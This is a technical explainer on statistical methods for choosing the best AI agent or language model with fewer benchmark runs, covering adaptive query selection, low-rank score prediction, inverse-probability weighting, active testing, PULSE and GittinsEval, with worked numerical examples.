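Fluid Benchmarking measures each model separately, so each gets queries near its own ability. To choose the best agent, the evaluator should use queries near the leaders' ability, even if that measures the other agents poorly.

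Suppose the two leaders have abilities of 1.0 and 1.4, and every query has a discrimination of 1.5. An adaptive test of a weak agent with ability −1 would pick queries of difficulty −1, because those are the most informative for that agent. The table shows how well such queries separate the leaders. The last column is the number of shared queries needed to rank the two correctly 95% of the time.

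| Difficulty | Weaker leader succeeds | Stronger leader succeeds | Difference | Discordant | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 95.3% | 97.3% | 0.021 | 7% | 443 |
| 0 | 81.8% | 89.1% | 0.073 | 25% | 124 |
| 1.0 | 50.0% | 64.6% | 0.146 | 50% | 61 |
| 1.2 | 42.6% | 57.4% | 0.149 | 51% | 60 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 8.3% | 0.036 | 12% | 257 |

The leaders' success rates differ by 0.149 on queries of difficulty 1.2, halfway between the leaders' abilities, but by only 0.021 on queries of difficulty −1. Results on the easier queries are less noisy because both agents nearly always succeed, but this only partly offsets the smaller difference, and the evaluator still needs about 7.4 times as many easy queries to tell the agents apart equally well.

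The formula implies that the stronger leader wins about 65% of discordant queries at every difficulty. Its odds of being the one that succeeds are exp(*a* × the gap in ability), or exp(0.6) ≈ 1.8 to 1 here. Difficulty therefore affects how often the leaders disagree, but how one-sided their disagreements are depends on the discrimination *a*. With *a* = 0.5, the odds would be only 1.2 to 1, and even queries of the ideal difficulty would take nine times as many runs to separate the leaders.

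Query difficulty doesn't have to be exactly optimal for separating the leaders. Queries of difficulty 1.0, which are ideal for measuring the weaker leader, take 61 runs per agent instead of 60. Matching queries to a much weaker agent wastes far more runs.

However, if each leader gets its own adaptive test, the two may attempt different queries, and the comparison depends on the fitted difficulties being right. If the model overestimates a query's difficulty, whichever agent attempts it gets too much credit. Running both leaders on the same queries, chosen for difficulties near the midpoint, protects the comparison from most such errors.

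Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues come closer to this aim in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026). Their method finds pairs of neighboring models in the current ranking whose order is still uncertain, picks a model from one of these pairs, and gives it the question most informative about that model's ability. They tested it on 21 language models in tasks such as summarization and translation, ranking four models at a time after calibrating the questions on the other 17.

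With 2% of the full evaluation budget, the method put about 87% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 81% for random sampling on the same budget. It uses queries to determine third and fourth place as well as first. An evaluator who only wants to find the best agent could restrict the method to the leader and the agents that might still overtake it.

### Filling in the missing scores

If no earlier agents have attempted the queries, the evaluator can still look for patterns in the candidates' own results. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with low-rank factorization, which approximates the score matrix using a few numbers per agent and per query. In the simplest version, rank 1, each agent and each query has one number, and the predicted score is their product. If agent A averages 0.8 and agent B averages 0.4 over repeated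 runs of one query, and A averages 0.6 on another, B's predicted score on the second query is half of A's, or 0.3.

Their method, UCB-E-LRF, combines these predictions with UCB-E, which gives the next run to the agent with the highest sum of average score and allowance for uncertainty. It works as follows:

1. Run a random 5% of the cells in the score matrix.
2. Fit 64 factorizations, each with a different random 5% of the results left out. Their average prediction fills each empty cell, and the spread of their predictions measures the uncertainty.
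3. For each agent, average the observed and predicted scores over all queries, then add a multiple of its average uncertainty. Select the agent with the highest total.
4. Run that agent on the query whose predicted score is most uncertain, refit the factorizations, and return to step 3.
5. When the budget runs out, choose the agent with the highest average of observed and predicted scores.

Zhou and colleagues tested this in a replay study on six score matrices, each with 103 to 205 candidates. Some candidates were different language models, others were different prompts for the same model, and none were multi-step agents. According to the paper, UCB-E and UCB-E-LRF could find the best candidate with 5–15% of the usual resources.

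In the 2024 version of their study, Zhou and colleagues reported a perfect success rate on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 open-ended instructions, after evaluating 8% of the matrix. Methods that chose cells without regard to earlier results needed 80–90%. A method succeeded if it chose a candidate within a small tolerance of the best, or one that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best.

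These percentages don't carry over directly to agents. Eight percent of 805 instructions is about 64 runs per model, slightly more than the average of 60 per agent in the running example. On an agent benchmark with 50 queries, 8% would be only four runs per agent.

The low-rank predictions helped only on the harder problems. When the best candidate stood out, plain UCB-E with random queries did slightly better, saving 2–3% more of the matrix. When many candidates were close, as with 205 prompts for mathematics problems, UCB-E-LRF reached high precision sooner and saved about 10% of the matrix. Much of that advantage disappeared when Zhou and colleagues kept the predictions but chose queries at random and used the ordinary UCB-E allowance, so choosing uncertain cells to query seems to matter more than predicting the remaining ones.

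Still, the method runs A on the queries where A's own score is hardest to predict, even if B is almost certain to get the same result. To choose between A and B, it would make more sense to find queries where the predicted difference between their scores is uncertain and run both agents on them.

### Agents that are better than anything tested before

New agents are often worth testing because they may be better than the old ones, but predictions from old agents are least reliable when the new ones are better. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a language model's score on a full benchmark from 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each. In one test, they split the models at random into known and new ones. In the other, the known models were the weakest half and the new models were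 the top 30%.

The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method | New models similar to known ones | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response theory combined with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

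The regressions used the known models to learn how results on the chosen questions relate to full scores. Their predictions were very accurate for models similar to the known ones but very inaccurate for stronger models. The plain average doesn't use the known models, so its accuracy was about the same in both tests.

For stronger models, only augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) beat the plain average, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. AIPW predicts the new model's results on the remaining questions, then corrects the average prediction using the errors it made on the random sample. The improvement was modest, about 13% with 50 questions and 2% with 200.

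Zhang and colleagues also conclude that random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions. Their results support this for stronger models, where random sampling had an error of 3.1 points with 100 questions and AIPW had 4.0 with 50. But for similar models, the best regression had a lower error with 50 questions (2.7 points) than random sampling had with 100 (3.3 points).

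Ndzomga's results suggest that errors in the scores don't necessarily change the ranking. But the error may differ between A and B.

The mid-range filter can discard the queries that best separate strong candidates. Suppose earlier agents' abilities follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The leaders, with abilities of 1.0 and 1.4, are then better than about 84% and 92% of earlier agents. Queries of difficulty 1.2 separate these leaders best, but only about 21% of earlier agents would have solved one, so the filter would discard them. It would keep queries that 50% of earlier agents solved, which take about twice as many runs to separate the leaders.

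An evaluator who expects strong candidates can move the band down, to pass rates of about 10–40% in this example, or calculate pass rates from only the best earlier agents. But a lower band contains more broken queries that no agent can solve properly, and the best earlier agents may be too few for reliable rates. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark occasionally and selecting new queries if the rank correlation falls below 0.75.

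Adaptive tests have a similar ceiling. Hofmann and colleagues point out that every question no earlier model answered correctly gets the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model soon reaches these questions, and the test cannot rank them by difficulty. Refitting the difficulties as new results arrive solves this.

A new model can also be unusual without being stronger. *ProEval* (2026) uses past results to estimate a new model's performance. On a set of arithmetic problems, three models behaved differently from the main cluster, and the past results gave little useful guidance about them.

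### How hard random queries are to beat

Selection rules are worth the trouble if they do much better than random queries, but the evidence that they do has weakened over time. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), which combines selected questions with item response theory, reported that random sampling needed about 400 questions per task to match its results with 100 on the Open LLM Leaderboard. On AlpacaEval, random sampling needed 200 to match 100. Both results come from random splits of the models, the case that favored selection in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

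Yauney and colleagues measured how far apart two models must be for a small set of questions to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time, which is closer to the problem of choosing a winner. With ten questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, most methods needed a gap of almost 15 points. The best method, Anchor Points, needed a gap of 6 points. It groups questions on which past models behave alike and keeps one from each group. With about 250 questions, random sampling was competitive with every selection method, and all of them could separate models 2 points apart.

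Few evaluators can run 250 queries per agent. In the running example, even the finalists under sequential halving get only 140, so agent testing falls in the range where query selection can still help. However, Yauney and colleagues generally chose questions using the results of 300 earlier models, about three times the number of agents in the largest record in Ndzomga's study.

Small question sets work worst when the candidates have similar scores. Among 32 models of the same size on MMLU-Pro, 51% of pairs were at most 5 points apart, too close for any method to rank reliably with 25 questions. The best model was easier to identify than those in the middle because its score was usually further from the others.

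*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 70 benchmarks, including ten for agents. The researchers kept 20% of each benchmark and measured the error in the estimated scores. On the agent benchmarks, the average error was 3.65 percentage points for random sampling, 3.80 for tinyBenchmarks and 7.19 for Anchor Points.

Random sampling occasionally produces much larger errors. Ling and colleagues attribute these to the models' similarity, because when most models succeed and fail on the same queries, an unusually easy sample raises all their scores together. Their method, BestRand, first runs a few cheap "probe" models on a pool of queries. It then draws many random subsets of the pool and keeps the one on which the probes' scores are closest to their averages over the whole pool. BestRand reduced the error on the agent benchmarks to 3.14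 points.

These shared shifts cancel out when all candidates attempt the same queries, so much of what BestRand corrects matters more for reporting scores than for choosing the best agent.

### Agents with different strengths

Item response theory with a single ability assumes that, on any query, a more able agent is more likely to succeed. In a rank-1 model, if agent B's predicted score is half of agent A's on one query, it is half of A's on every query. Neither model can represent one agent being better than another at writing code but worse at using a browser.

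This can change which agent wins. Suppose half of the queries involve code and half involve the web. A solves 80% of the code queries and 60% of the web queries, or 70% overall. B solves 85% and 45%, or 65% overall. If earlier agents failed most of the web queries, a mid-range filter might keep a set that is 80% code queries. On that set, A would score 76% on average and B 77%, so the filter would favor the wrong agent however many queries it kept. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing queries separately within each kind of task and keeping the original proportions.

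More flexible statistical models don't necessarily predict better. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they gave each evaluated model several abilities instead of one, and Zhou and colleagues found that rank 1 consistently beat ranks 2 and 5. Extra parameters need more data, so the simpler versions may have done better more because data was scarce than because the evaluated models really differed along a single scale.

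Agents' results seem even less orderly. In Ndzomga's records, the average correlation between results on two tasks from the same benchmark ranged from 0.03 on Online Mind2Web to 0.30 on Terminal-Bench. Noise from single runs partly explains these low correlations, but at 0.03, knowing which agents solved one task barely helps predict which will solve another. The filter still ranked agents well on Online Mind2Web because it added up results from about 95 tasks, but predicting one agent's result on one task would be much harder.

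### How much early data the predictions need

Ndzomga suggests that 5 to 10 earlier agents are enough for a usable first estimate of pass rates, but that stable comparisons need about 15. If an average agent has an even chance of solving a query, the observed pass rate from five independent agents falls outside the 30–70% band 38% of the time, compared with 11% for ten agents. With only five agents, the filter would therefore discard many of its best queries by accident, although others would usually remain.

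Collecting this information for a single choice makes little sense. Running ten agents on GAIA's 165 queries takes 1,650 runs, more than three times the budget in the running example. Balkır and colleagues calculate that their adaptive test saves enough work to make up for its calibration only after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset. The filter and the adaptive test are therefore most useful on a public benchmark with published results for each agent and query, or for a team that tests new versions on the same queries for months.

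UCB-E-LRF doesn't need past agents, but it does need many candidates. With 153 models, its 5% warm-up gives nearly eight results per query. With eight agents, it gives 0.4, so most queries have no results and the factorization cannot estimate their difficulty. Even if the scores followed a rank-1 pattern with no noise, filling in the matrix for eight agents and 500 queries would take at least 507 runs, more than the entire budget of 480. Adding rows for past agents would help, provided those agents resemble the new ones.

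The wording of a new query may partly indicate its difficulty. Truong et al. (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, trained a difficulty predictor for adaptive testing and report better reliability and efficiency than common practice across 22 benchmarks and 183 language models. *ProEval* used similarities between prompts to apply what it had learned from other benchmarks to a new one. With a budget of 1% of the questions, it estimated scores more accurately than random sampling on six of nine datasets and less accurately on three. The difficulty of an agent's task is harder to predict from its wording, because a short bug report can lead to an hour of work.

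If the evaluator uses predictions only to choose queries and keeps a balanced mix of tasks, a bad prediction mostly wastes runs. UCB-E-LRF also includes its predictions in the final averages, where they can change the winner. Averages of only observed scores can also mislead. If the evaluator runs A only on queries that A has about an even chance of solving, A will score around 50%, although its true success rate is 70%.

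## Correcting the scores when queries are not chosen at random

A selection rule that favors informative queries produces a sample that doesn't represent the pool, so scores averaged over that sample are biased. This can change which agent ranks first, because the bias raises or lowers each agent's score by an amount that depends on its strengths.

### How informative queries can pick the wrong agent

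Suppose that 80% of the queries in a pool are easy and 20% are hard. Two agents, again called A and B but with different success rates from those in the running example, perform as follows:

| | Easy queries | Hard queries | Whole pool | Sample that is half hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

A is slightly better on the whole pool, where it scores 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78. But a rule that selects queries on which the agents are likely to disagree will over-sample hard queries. If the agents' results are independent within each type, they disagree on 48% of hard queries and 22% of easy ones. When half of the chosen queries are hard, B appears to lead by five points.

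B has the higher expected score when hard queries make up more than 25% of the sample. Extra runs make mistakenly choosing B more likely, because the averages converge to 0.60 for A and 0.65 for B. B scores higher about 80% of the time with 100 shared queries, and more than 99% of the time with 1,000.

### Inverse-probability weighting

The evaluator can recover the true order by weighting each result by its query type's share of the pool divided by that type's share of the sample. Easy queries get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and hard ones get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. On 50 easy and 50 hard queries, A solves about 45 and 15, so its weighted score is (45 × 1.6 + 15 × 0.4)/100 = 0.78, compared with 0.77 for B.

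Inverse-probability weighting extends this to single queries. If the pool has *N* queries and the selection rule draws query *i* with probability q(*i*), its result gets the weight 1/(*N* q(*i*)). On average, each draw then contributes

Σ q(i) × scoreᵢ / (N q(i)) = Σ scoreᵢ / N,

which is the agent's average over the whole pool. The probabilities cancel, so the rule can favor any queries it likes without biasing the result. It can also change its probabilities as results arrive, provided it fixes them before each draw. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) describes this weighting as standard for experiments of that kind.

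The correction depends on having the right selection probabilities. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that when an algorithm makes its own random draws, the bias of its sample is known exactly. An evaluator who has to guess the probabilities afterwards is much worse off. For example, *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) measured how faithful a language model's written reasoning was on problems the model had answered correctly, then tried to correct for leaving out the others by estimating each problem's chance of selection from its number of steps. The weights removed only 23% of the bias, giving an estimate of 0.564 when the true value was 0.507.

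The evaluator can also choose weights to match a mix of queries other than the pool's. If half of the buyer's future work will be hard, hard queries should get half the total weight, and B is the right choice.

### What reweighting costs

Weighted results are noisier because a few heavily weighted queries can dominate the average. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each result. With 50 weights of 1.6 and 50 of 0.4, it is 100²/136, or about 74, so by this measure the 100 weighted queries give about as precise an average as 74 unweighted ones.

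The loss of precision is smaller when comparing two agents that attempt the same queries, because they share the weights. With 100 draws, the standard error of A's own weighted score is 0.075, compared with 0.041 for a random sample. The standard error of the difference between A and B is 0.057, compared with 0.052 for a random sample. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of queries (the Hájek estimator) brings the standard error of A's own score back down to about 0.041.

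The next table shows how often A finishes ahead of B.

| Shared queries | Half hard, plain average | Half hard, weighted | Random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 57% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 71% | 73% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | 96% | 97% |

Weighting restores the right order, but queries chosen at random would have given the same precision with about 15% fewer runs. The rule draws each hard query four times as often as each easy one, which is too often because hard queries are only about twice as likely to be discordant. The ideal rule draws each query in proportion to the square root of its chance of being discordant, as in Sawade and colleagues' rule for comparing two models. Each hard query is then about 1.5 times as likely to be drawn as an easy one, and hard queries make up 27% of the sample.

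Even this ideal rule needs only 3% fewer queries than random sampling. It also needs the weights, because when 27% of the sampled queries are hard, the unweighted averages already put B ahead. Adaptive selection saves much more when some queries are far more likely than others to separate the agents and the evaluator can identify those queries in advance.

### Why every query needs some chance of selection

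Weighting cannot correct for queries that the rule never draws. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that the resulting bias is exactly the excluded queries' contribution to the average. If the rule never draws hard queries, which contribute 0.06 to A's average and 0.09 to B's, the weighted scores approach 0.72 for A and 0.68 for B. A then appears to lead by four points instead of one. If the rule never draws easy queries, B appears to lead by 0.09 to 0.06.

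This is a problem for any method that always takes the top-ranked query, as Select-LLM does, because every other query has no chance of selection at that step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either turning the ranking into probabilities or sometimes choosing a query uniformly at random.

Occasional random choices satisfy the theory but can be very inefficient. Suppose the evaluator has a pool of 1,000 queries, follows a fixed ranking 90% of the time, and otherwise picks uniformly at random. A query that is not top-ranked has a probability of 0.1/1,000, so its weight is 10, while the top-ranked query has a weight of about 0.001. After 100 draws, the ten or so random queries carry nearly all the weight, so the effective sample size is about 10 and the other 90 runs barely count. Letting each query's probability vary smoothly with its expected value avoids most of this waste.

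### Active testing

An evaluator rarely wants to run the same query twice, so each draw removes a query from the pool. The simple weights no longer work because they don't account for the results already known. Farquhar and colleagues start from an estimate of the mean score that the evaluator can make at each draw. The evaluator divides the new result by the probability of drawing that query, which estimates the total score of the queries that were untested before the draw, then adds the scores already known and divides the sum by *N*. Each of these estimates is unbiased, and so is their plain average.

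But the plain average gives early draws too much influence. With purely random selection of 100 queries from 1,000, the first result would get a weight of 1.099 and the last 0.901, although there is no reason to treat them differently. The levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) fixes this by giving the *m*-th of *M* results the weight

vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1) q(iₘ)) − 1].

Every weight is 1 if queries are selected uniformly or if the evaluator runs the whole pool, and in the second case the estimate equals the exact score. If a rule that divides its draws equally between easy and hard queries selects 100 from a pool of 1,000, the first result gets a weight of 1.54 if its query is easy and 0.46 if it is hard.

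Farquhar and colleagues developed LURE for training models. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses it to measure how well a finished model performs. The ideal way to estimate one model's average loss, or average error, is to draw each query with probability proportional to the model's loss on it. Every weighted result is then the same, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Since the losses are unknown, a second model, called a surrogate, predicts them.

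For image classifiers, this took about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which is harder. Kossen and colleagues also tried selecting the images the classifier was least sure of and taking an unweighted average. This overestimated the error and had high variance, so leaving out the weights didn't make the result steadier. They set a minimum probability of selecting each image to stop a badly wrong surrogate from producing enormous weights.

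### The extension to language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label is impractical for large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead gave the surrogate a few labeled examples in its prompt and then left it unchanged. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for evaluating a model ten times its size.

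Active testing reduced squared error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, across four text-classification datasets and four versions of the target model. Because squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, this is equivalent to random sampling with about 1.5 times as many labels. The surrogate could also choose questions well without any answers from the target model, which matters when running the target is the main expense. In a test where the labels were already known and only the target's runs cost money, as with most agent benchmarks, active testing beat random sampling on three datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

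Active testing failed when the surrogate was strong and some labels were wrong. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, it performed poorly with a 70-billion-parameter surrogate and a target model of the same size. Of the 45 examples with the highest loss, 75% were mislabeled, and removing the worst examples fixed the problem. An agent benchmark with broken graders could cause the same failure.

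LURE also can't revise an old weight when the surrogate improves, so bad early predictions continue to add noise. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) avoids weights by averaging the surrogate's predicted losses over the whole pool. The evaluator can then select queries in any way, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. With the fixed, low-compute surrogates that Berrada and colleagues used, this approach did well in one setting but was much less accurate than LURE in the others.

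All of these methods estimate one model's performance. An evaluator who used them to choose an agent would spend many runs on queries that both A and B fail, since those add the most to each agent's loss. A surrogate used for choosing an agent should predict on which queries the agents' results will differ.

### PULSE: predictions with a correction

PULSE, short for Prediction-Powered Unbiased Low-Rank Sequential Evaluation, is Tolochinsky and colleagues' method for finding the best language model. It predicts missing scores from a low-rank model but doesn't assume that the predictions are right. It works as follows:

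1. Fit the low-rank model to earlier models' results and keep what it has learned about each question.
2. Run every new model on a starting batch of random questions, and use the results to predict its other scores.
3. Choose a model with the UCB-E index, using the current estimates in place of plain averages.
4. Run that model on a random batch of questions it has not yet attempted.
5. Use the errors in the predictions for that batch to correct the model's estimated score, then return to step 3. Refit the predictions from time to time.
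6. When the budget runs out, pick the model with the highest estimate.

The correction is easiest to follow with one question at a time. Suppose a benchmark has *n* questions and a model has not attempted *u* of them. PULSE picks one of the *u* at random, with predicted score ŝ, and observes the score *s*. Its new estimate is

(1/n) × [ known scores + λ × (predictions for the u questions) + u × (s − λŝ) ],

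where the first two terms in the brackets are sums and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the predictions.

Say a model has attempted 40 of 100 questions and solved 30. The predictions for the other 60 add up to 42, but the model would solve only 36. Filling in the predictions gives a score of (30 + 42)/100 = 0.72, while the true score is 0.66. PULSE then runs the model on one of the 60 questions, for which the prediction was 0.8. If the model fails, then with λ = 1 the correction is 60 × (0 − 0.8) = −48, and the estimate drops to (72 − 48)/100 = 0.24. If the model succeeds, the correction is 60 × (1 − 0.8) = +12, and the estimate rises to (72 + 12)/100 = 0.84.

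Either number alone is a poor estimate, but the average correction over all 60 questions PULSE might have picked is 36 − 42 = −6, which gives exactly 0.66. The predictions cancel out however bad they are, as long as PULSE fixes them and λ before seeing the new score. The AIPW method that Zhang and colleagues tested also adds this kind of correction to its predictions.

PULSE scores each model by averaging the estimates from the steps at which it selected that model. This average can be biased even if each estimate is unbiased, because the number of steps depends on the results. A model that does badly early on may get no further runs, so its estimate stays low. The same can happen with ordinary UCB-E.

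### How much the predictions help

The best value of λ is the covariance between the actual and predicted scores on the remaining questions, divided by the variance of the predictions. With that value, the variance of a single step is

(1 − ρ²) × the variance without predictions,

where ρ is the correlation between actual and predicted scores. A correlation of 0.3 removes 9% of the variance, 0.5 removes 25%, and 0.7 removes 49%. Tolochinsky and colleagues also prove that the variance of the running estimate, given everything before the latest step, is at most (1 − ρ²) times the variance of a plain average. That covers only the noise added by the latest step. But the errors of different steps are uncorrelated, so the full reduction should be close to this factor while a model has attempted only a small part of the benchmark.

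The ideal λ depends on scores that PULSE hasn't collected, so it calculates a substitute from the predictions and the average of past corrections. The (1 − ρ²) bound doesn't cover this substitute. The formula reduces λ if the predictions have been too low and sets it to its maximum of 1 if they have been too high. But the variance depends on whether the predictions are higher for questions the model solves than for those it fails, not on whether they are too high or too low overall. A poor λ adds noise but doesn't bias the individual steps.

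Run-to-run variation also limits how much predictions can help. By Wang's rule of thumb, about half the variance in one agent's scores comes from differences between queries and half from luck on a single run. Even a perfect forecast of the agent's chance of success on each query would then remove only about half the variance.

Shared queries can reduce variance as much as predictions can, without any earlier data. In the running example, they cut the variance of the difference between A and B by 66%, and predictions would need a correlation of about 0.81 to match that. PULSE draws questions separately for each model, so it doesn't get this benefit directly.

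### What PULSE saved

Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE in a replay study on two collections of questions, one of about 12,000 and one of 9,500. They learned the question patterns from about 2,200 older models, then looked for the best of the newer models, including in groups of 1,000 where the top two were about 1, 2 or 3 points apart. They repeated each experiment 500 times.

PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E, which uses no predictions, to identify the best model 95% of the time. It was also more accurate at every budget. A third method, which filled in the missing scores with predictions but left out the correction, did worse than UCB-E throughout. The experiment doesn't directly test UCB-E-LRF, which also includes uncorrected predictions in its averages but chooses questions differently.

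The batches of 64 questions that PULSE used in these experiments are too large for an evaluator with eight agents and a budget of 480 runs, because the starting batches alone would take 512. Smaller batches would fit the budget, but few agent benchmarks have enough past results to learn reliable patterns from.

Small benchmarks cause another problem for PULSE. It gives each of its steps equal weight, so noise from the early steps never fully disappears. Suppose an agent with a success rate of 0.70 has attempted all 50 queries of a benchmark, one at a time, and the predictions were useless. The evaluator knows the agent's exact score, but the PULSE estimate would still have a standard error of about 0.04. In that case the evaluator should use the exact score. Levelling the weights, as LURE does, might reduce the error before all the queries have been attempted.

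### Adaptive choice of queries

PULSE chooses adaptively which model to run but draws questions uniformly. Tolochinsky and colleagues leave adaptive choice of questions to future work and point to a method that already does it for a single model. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) describes that method, Factorized Active Querying (FAQ). FAQ uses the same kind of correction but divides each prediction error by the probability of drawing that question.

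The best probability of drawing a question is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's chance of answering it correctly. A question with *p* = 0.5 is 2.3 times as likely to be drawn as one with *p* = 0.95. This is a gentler version of the mid-range filter, which would drop the second question. FAQ begins by favoring questions that improve its predictions, then moves towards this rule. In its usual setting, it also makes 5% of the draws uniformly at random, so no prediction error gets a weight above 20.

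FAQ matched the precision of random sampling with a quarter to a fifth as many questions when it had complete results from 2,200 earlier models. The gain was at most a factor of 1.32 when it had no past results on the benchmark and only patterns transferred from another one. Wu and colleagues say FAQ would also work for agent benchmarks with pass/fail results, but they didn't test it on any.

Later work suggests that PULSE may lose little by drawing questions uniformly. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) compares selection rules for estimating one model's score, using error bounds that remain valid whenever testing stops. No rule was best throughout, and uniform sampling was competitive in all five settings for one of the paper's two ways of building the bounds. When a rule gives some questions very small probabilities, the bounds must allow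 for very large weights, so they narrow more slowly. The simulations used artificial data with 500 questions and did not test choosing between several models.

### When a plain average is good enough

Select-LLM and the mid-range filter use unweighted averages of the scores on selected queries. This avoids the noise from extreme weights but leaves the selection bias in place. Select-LLM beat its competitors on every dataset in its replay study, so the bias can't have determined most of those results.

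Leaving out queries on which two agents get the same result doesn't change which agent scores higher. In the running example, A alone succeeds on 10% of queries and B alone on 5%. If the evaluator graded only those queries, A would score 67% and B 33%, which greatly exaggerates the gap but keeps A ahead. The order can change if the evaluator favors some kinds of disagreement over others. In the pool of easy and hard queries, A wins slightly more of the disagreements overall, but B wins most of the hard ones, so an evaluator who favors hard queries could rank B first.

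Filling half the sample with hard queries moved the difference between A and B by six points, enough to reverse a one-point lead but not a 20-point one. Plain averages are therefore fairly safe for eliminating weak agents but riskier for choosing between the closely matched agents that remain.

The evaluator can check whether weighting would change the winner by averaging the results separately for each type of query. If the same agent leads on every type, it leads under any mix of them. If different agents lead on different types, the evaluator should weight each type's average by that type's share of the pool. This works only if the queries within each type are roughly a random sample of that type.

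Even if a plain average over the selected queries identifies the best agent, it is a poor estimate of how often that agent will succeed. The average cost of those runs can also be a poor estimate of the agent's usual cost. To estimate either figure well, the evaluator needs to weight the results or use a separate random sample of queries.

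## Unequal costs, repeated runs and unreliable graders

So far, we have assumed that every run costs the same and every grade is correct. In practice, costs can differ widely. Hugging Face reports a 33-fold spread in cost between agent configurations attempting identical tasks. If one agent costs $2 per run and another $20, one run of the second uses as much of the budget as ten runs of the first.

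### Putting a price on more testing

GittinsEval, the method of Xie and colleagues, weighs what the evaluator might learn from more testing against what the testing costs. It adapts the Gittins index, a rule from the 1970s for dividing effort among uncertain options. Xie and colleagues developed it for choosing among language models, prompts and settings, not multi-step agents. It works as follows:

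1. Start with a belief about each candidate's mean score, in the form of a bell curve. The general version centers it on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2.
2. Run a candidate on a small batch of new queries and update the belief about it.
3. Calculate an index for each candidate from the belief, the price and the number of batches left.
4. Give the next batch to the unfinished candidate with the highest index.
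5. Stop when the candidate with the highest index has attempted every query, or when the money runs out.

The update in step 2 moves the estimate part of the way towards the new result:

new mean = old mean + [v / (v + τ²)] × (batch average − old mean).

Here *v* is the variance of the current belief and τ² is the noise variance of the batch average. GittinsEval sets τ² to 1/(4*B*) for a batch of *B* queries, the largest value possible for pass/fail scores. If a candidate solves six of its first eight queries, the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.64 and the standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.13.

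To see what the index means, suppose the evaluator could stop testing a candidate and take another agent with a known score of α. If α is low, further testing is worth its price, because the candidate may well turn out better. If α is high, it isn't. The index is the value of α at which testing stops paying. When only one batch is left, it solves

average of max(s′ − α, 0) = c,

where s′ is the estimate after the batch and *c* is the price of the batch, converted into units of score.

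Suppose two agents have each solved six of eight queries, so both estimates are 0.64. Another eight queries would complete each agent's test and typically move its estimate by about 0.08. The evaluator would pay $80 for an extra percentage point in the final agent's success rate.

| | Cheap agent | Expensive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price per run | $2 | $20 |
| Price of a batch | $16 | $160 |
| Price in units of score | 0.002 | 0.020 |
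| Index | 0.765 | 0.667 |

If a third agent is known to score 0.70, testing either the cheap or the expensive agent on another batch would raise the expected score of the final choice by about 0.010, which is worth about $83. A batch costs $16 for the cheap agent and $160 for the expensive one, so the evaluator should test only the cheap agent further.

When more batches remain, GittinsEval works backwards from the last one. The difference between the index and the current estimate depends on the price and the number of batches completed, but not on the estimate itself. GittinsEval can therefore calculate all the differences in advance and look them up during testing.

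### Choosing cautiously when the money runs out

Xie and colleagues prove that this policy is optimal under their statistical model if the evaluator may choose only a candidate that has attempted every query. Few evaluators have the budget to run a candidate on every query, so GittinsEval has a separate rule for recommending a candidate at any moment. It picks the candidate whose estimate minus one standard deviation is highest.

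On a large benchmark, the candidate that solved six of eight queries would get 0.64 − 0.13 = 0.51. One that solved 25 of 40 has a lower estimate, 0.61, but a standard deviation of only 0.07, so it gets about 0.53 and becomes the recommendation. The rule doesn't affect which candidate GittinsEval tests next.

In one run on the mathematics set GSM8K, the recommendation changed 38 times under the cautious rule, compared with 139 times when always recommending the agent with the highest estimate. The cautious rule also reduced average simple regret over the run from 0.048 to 0.029. When the starting belief already matched the difficulty of the benchmark, the rule hardly changed regret.

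In their replay study, Xie and colleagues tested both equal prices and prices based on what providers charge. GittinsEval often brought simple regret close to zero at 1–2% of the cost of complete testing, and its stopping rule typically ended testing at 1–10%. The GSM8K matrix has 122 candidates and 1,000 questions, so at equal prices 1–2% is still 1,220 to 2,440 runs. Two older Bayesian optimization methods sometimes had lower regret than GittinsEval on MMLU subjects with few questions.

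When to stop depends on how many dollars a point of score is worth. Xie and colleagues chose that value using the same benchmarks they tested on, so a new user may stop at a worse time.

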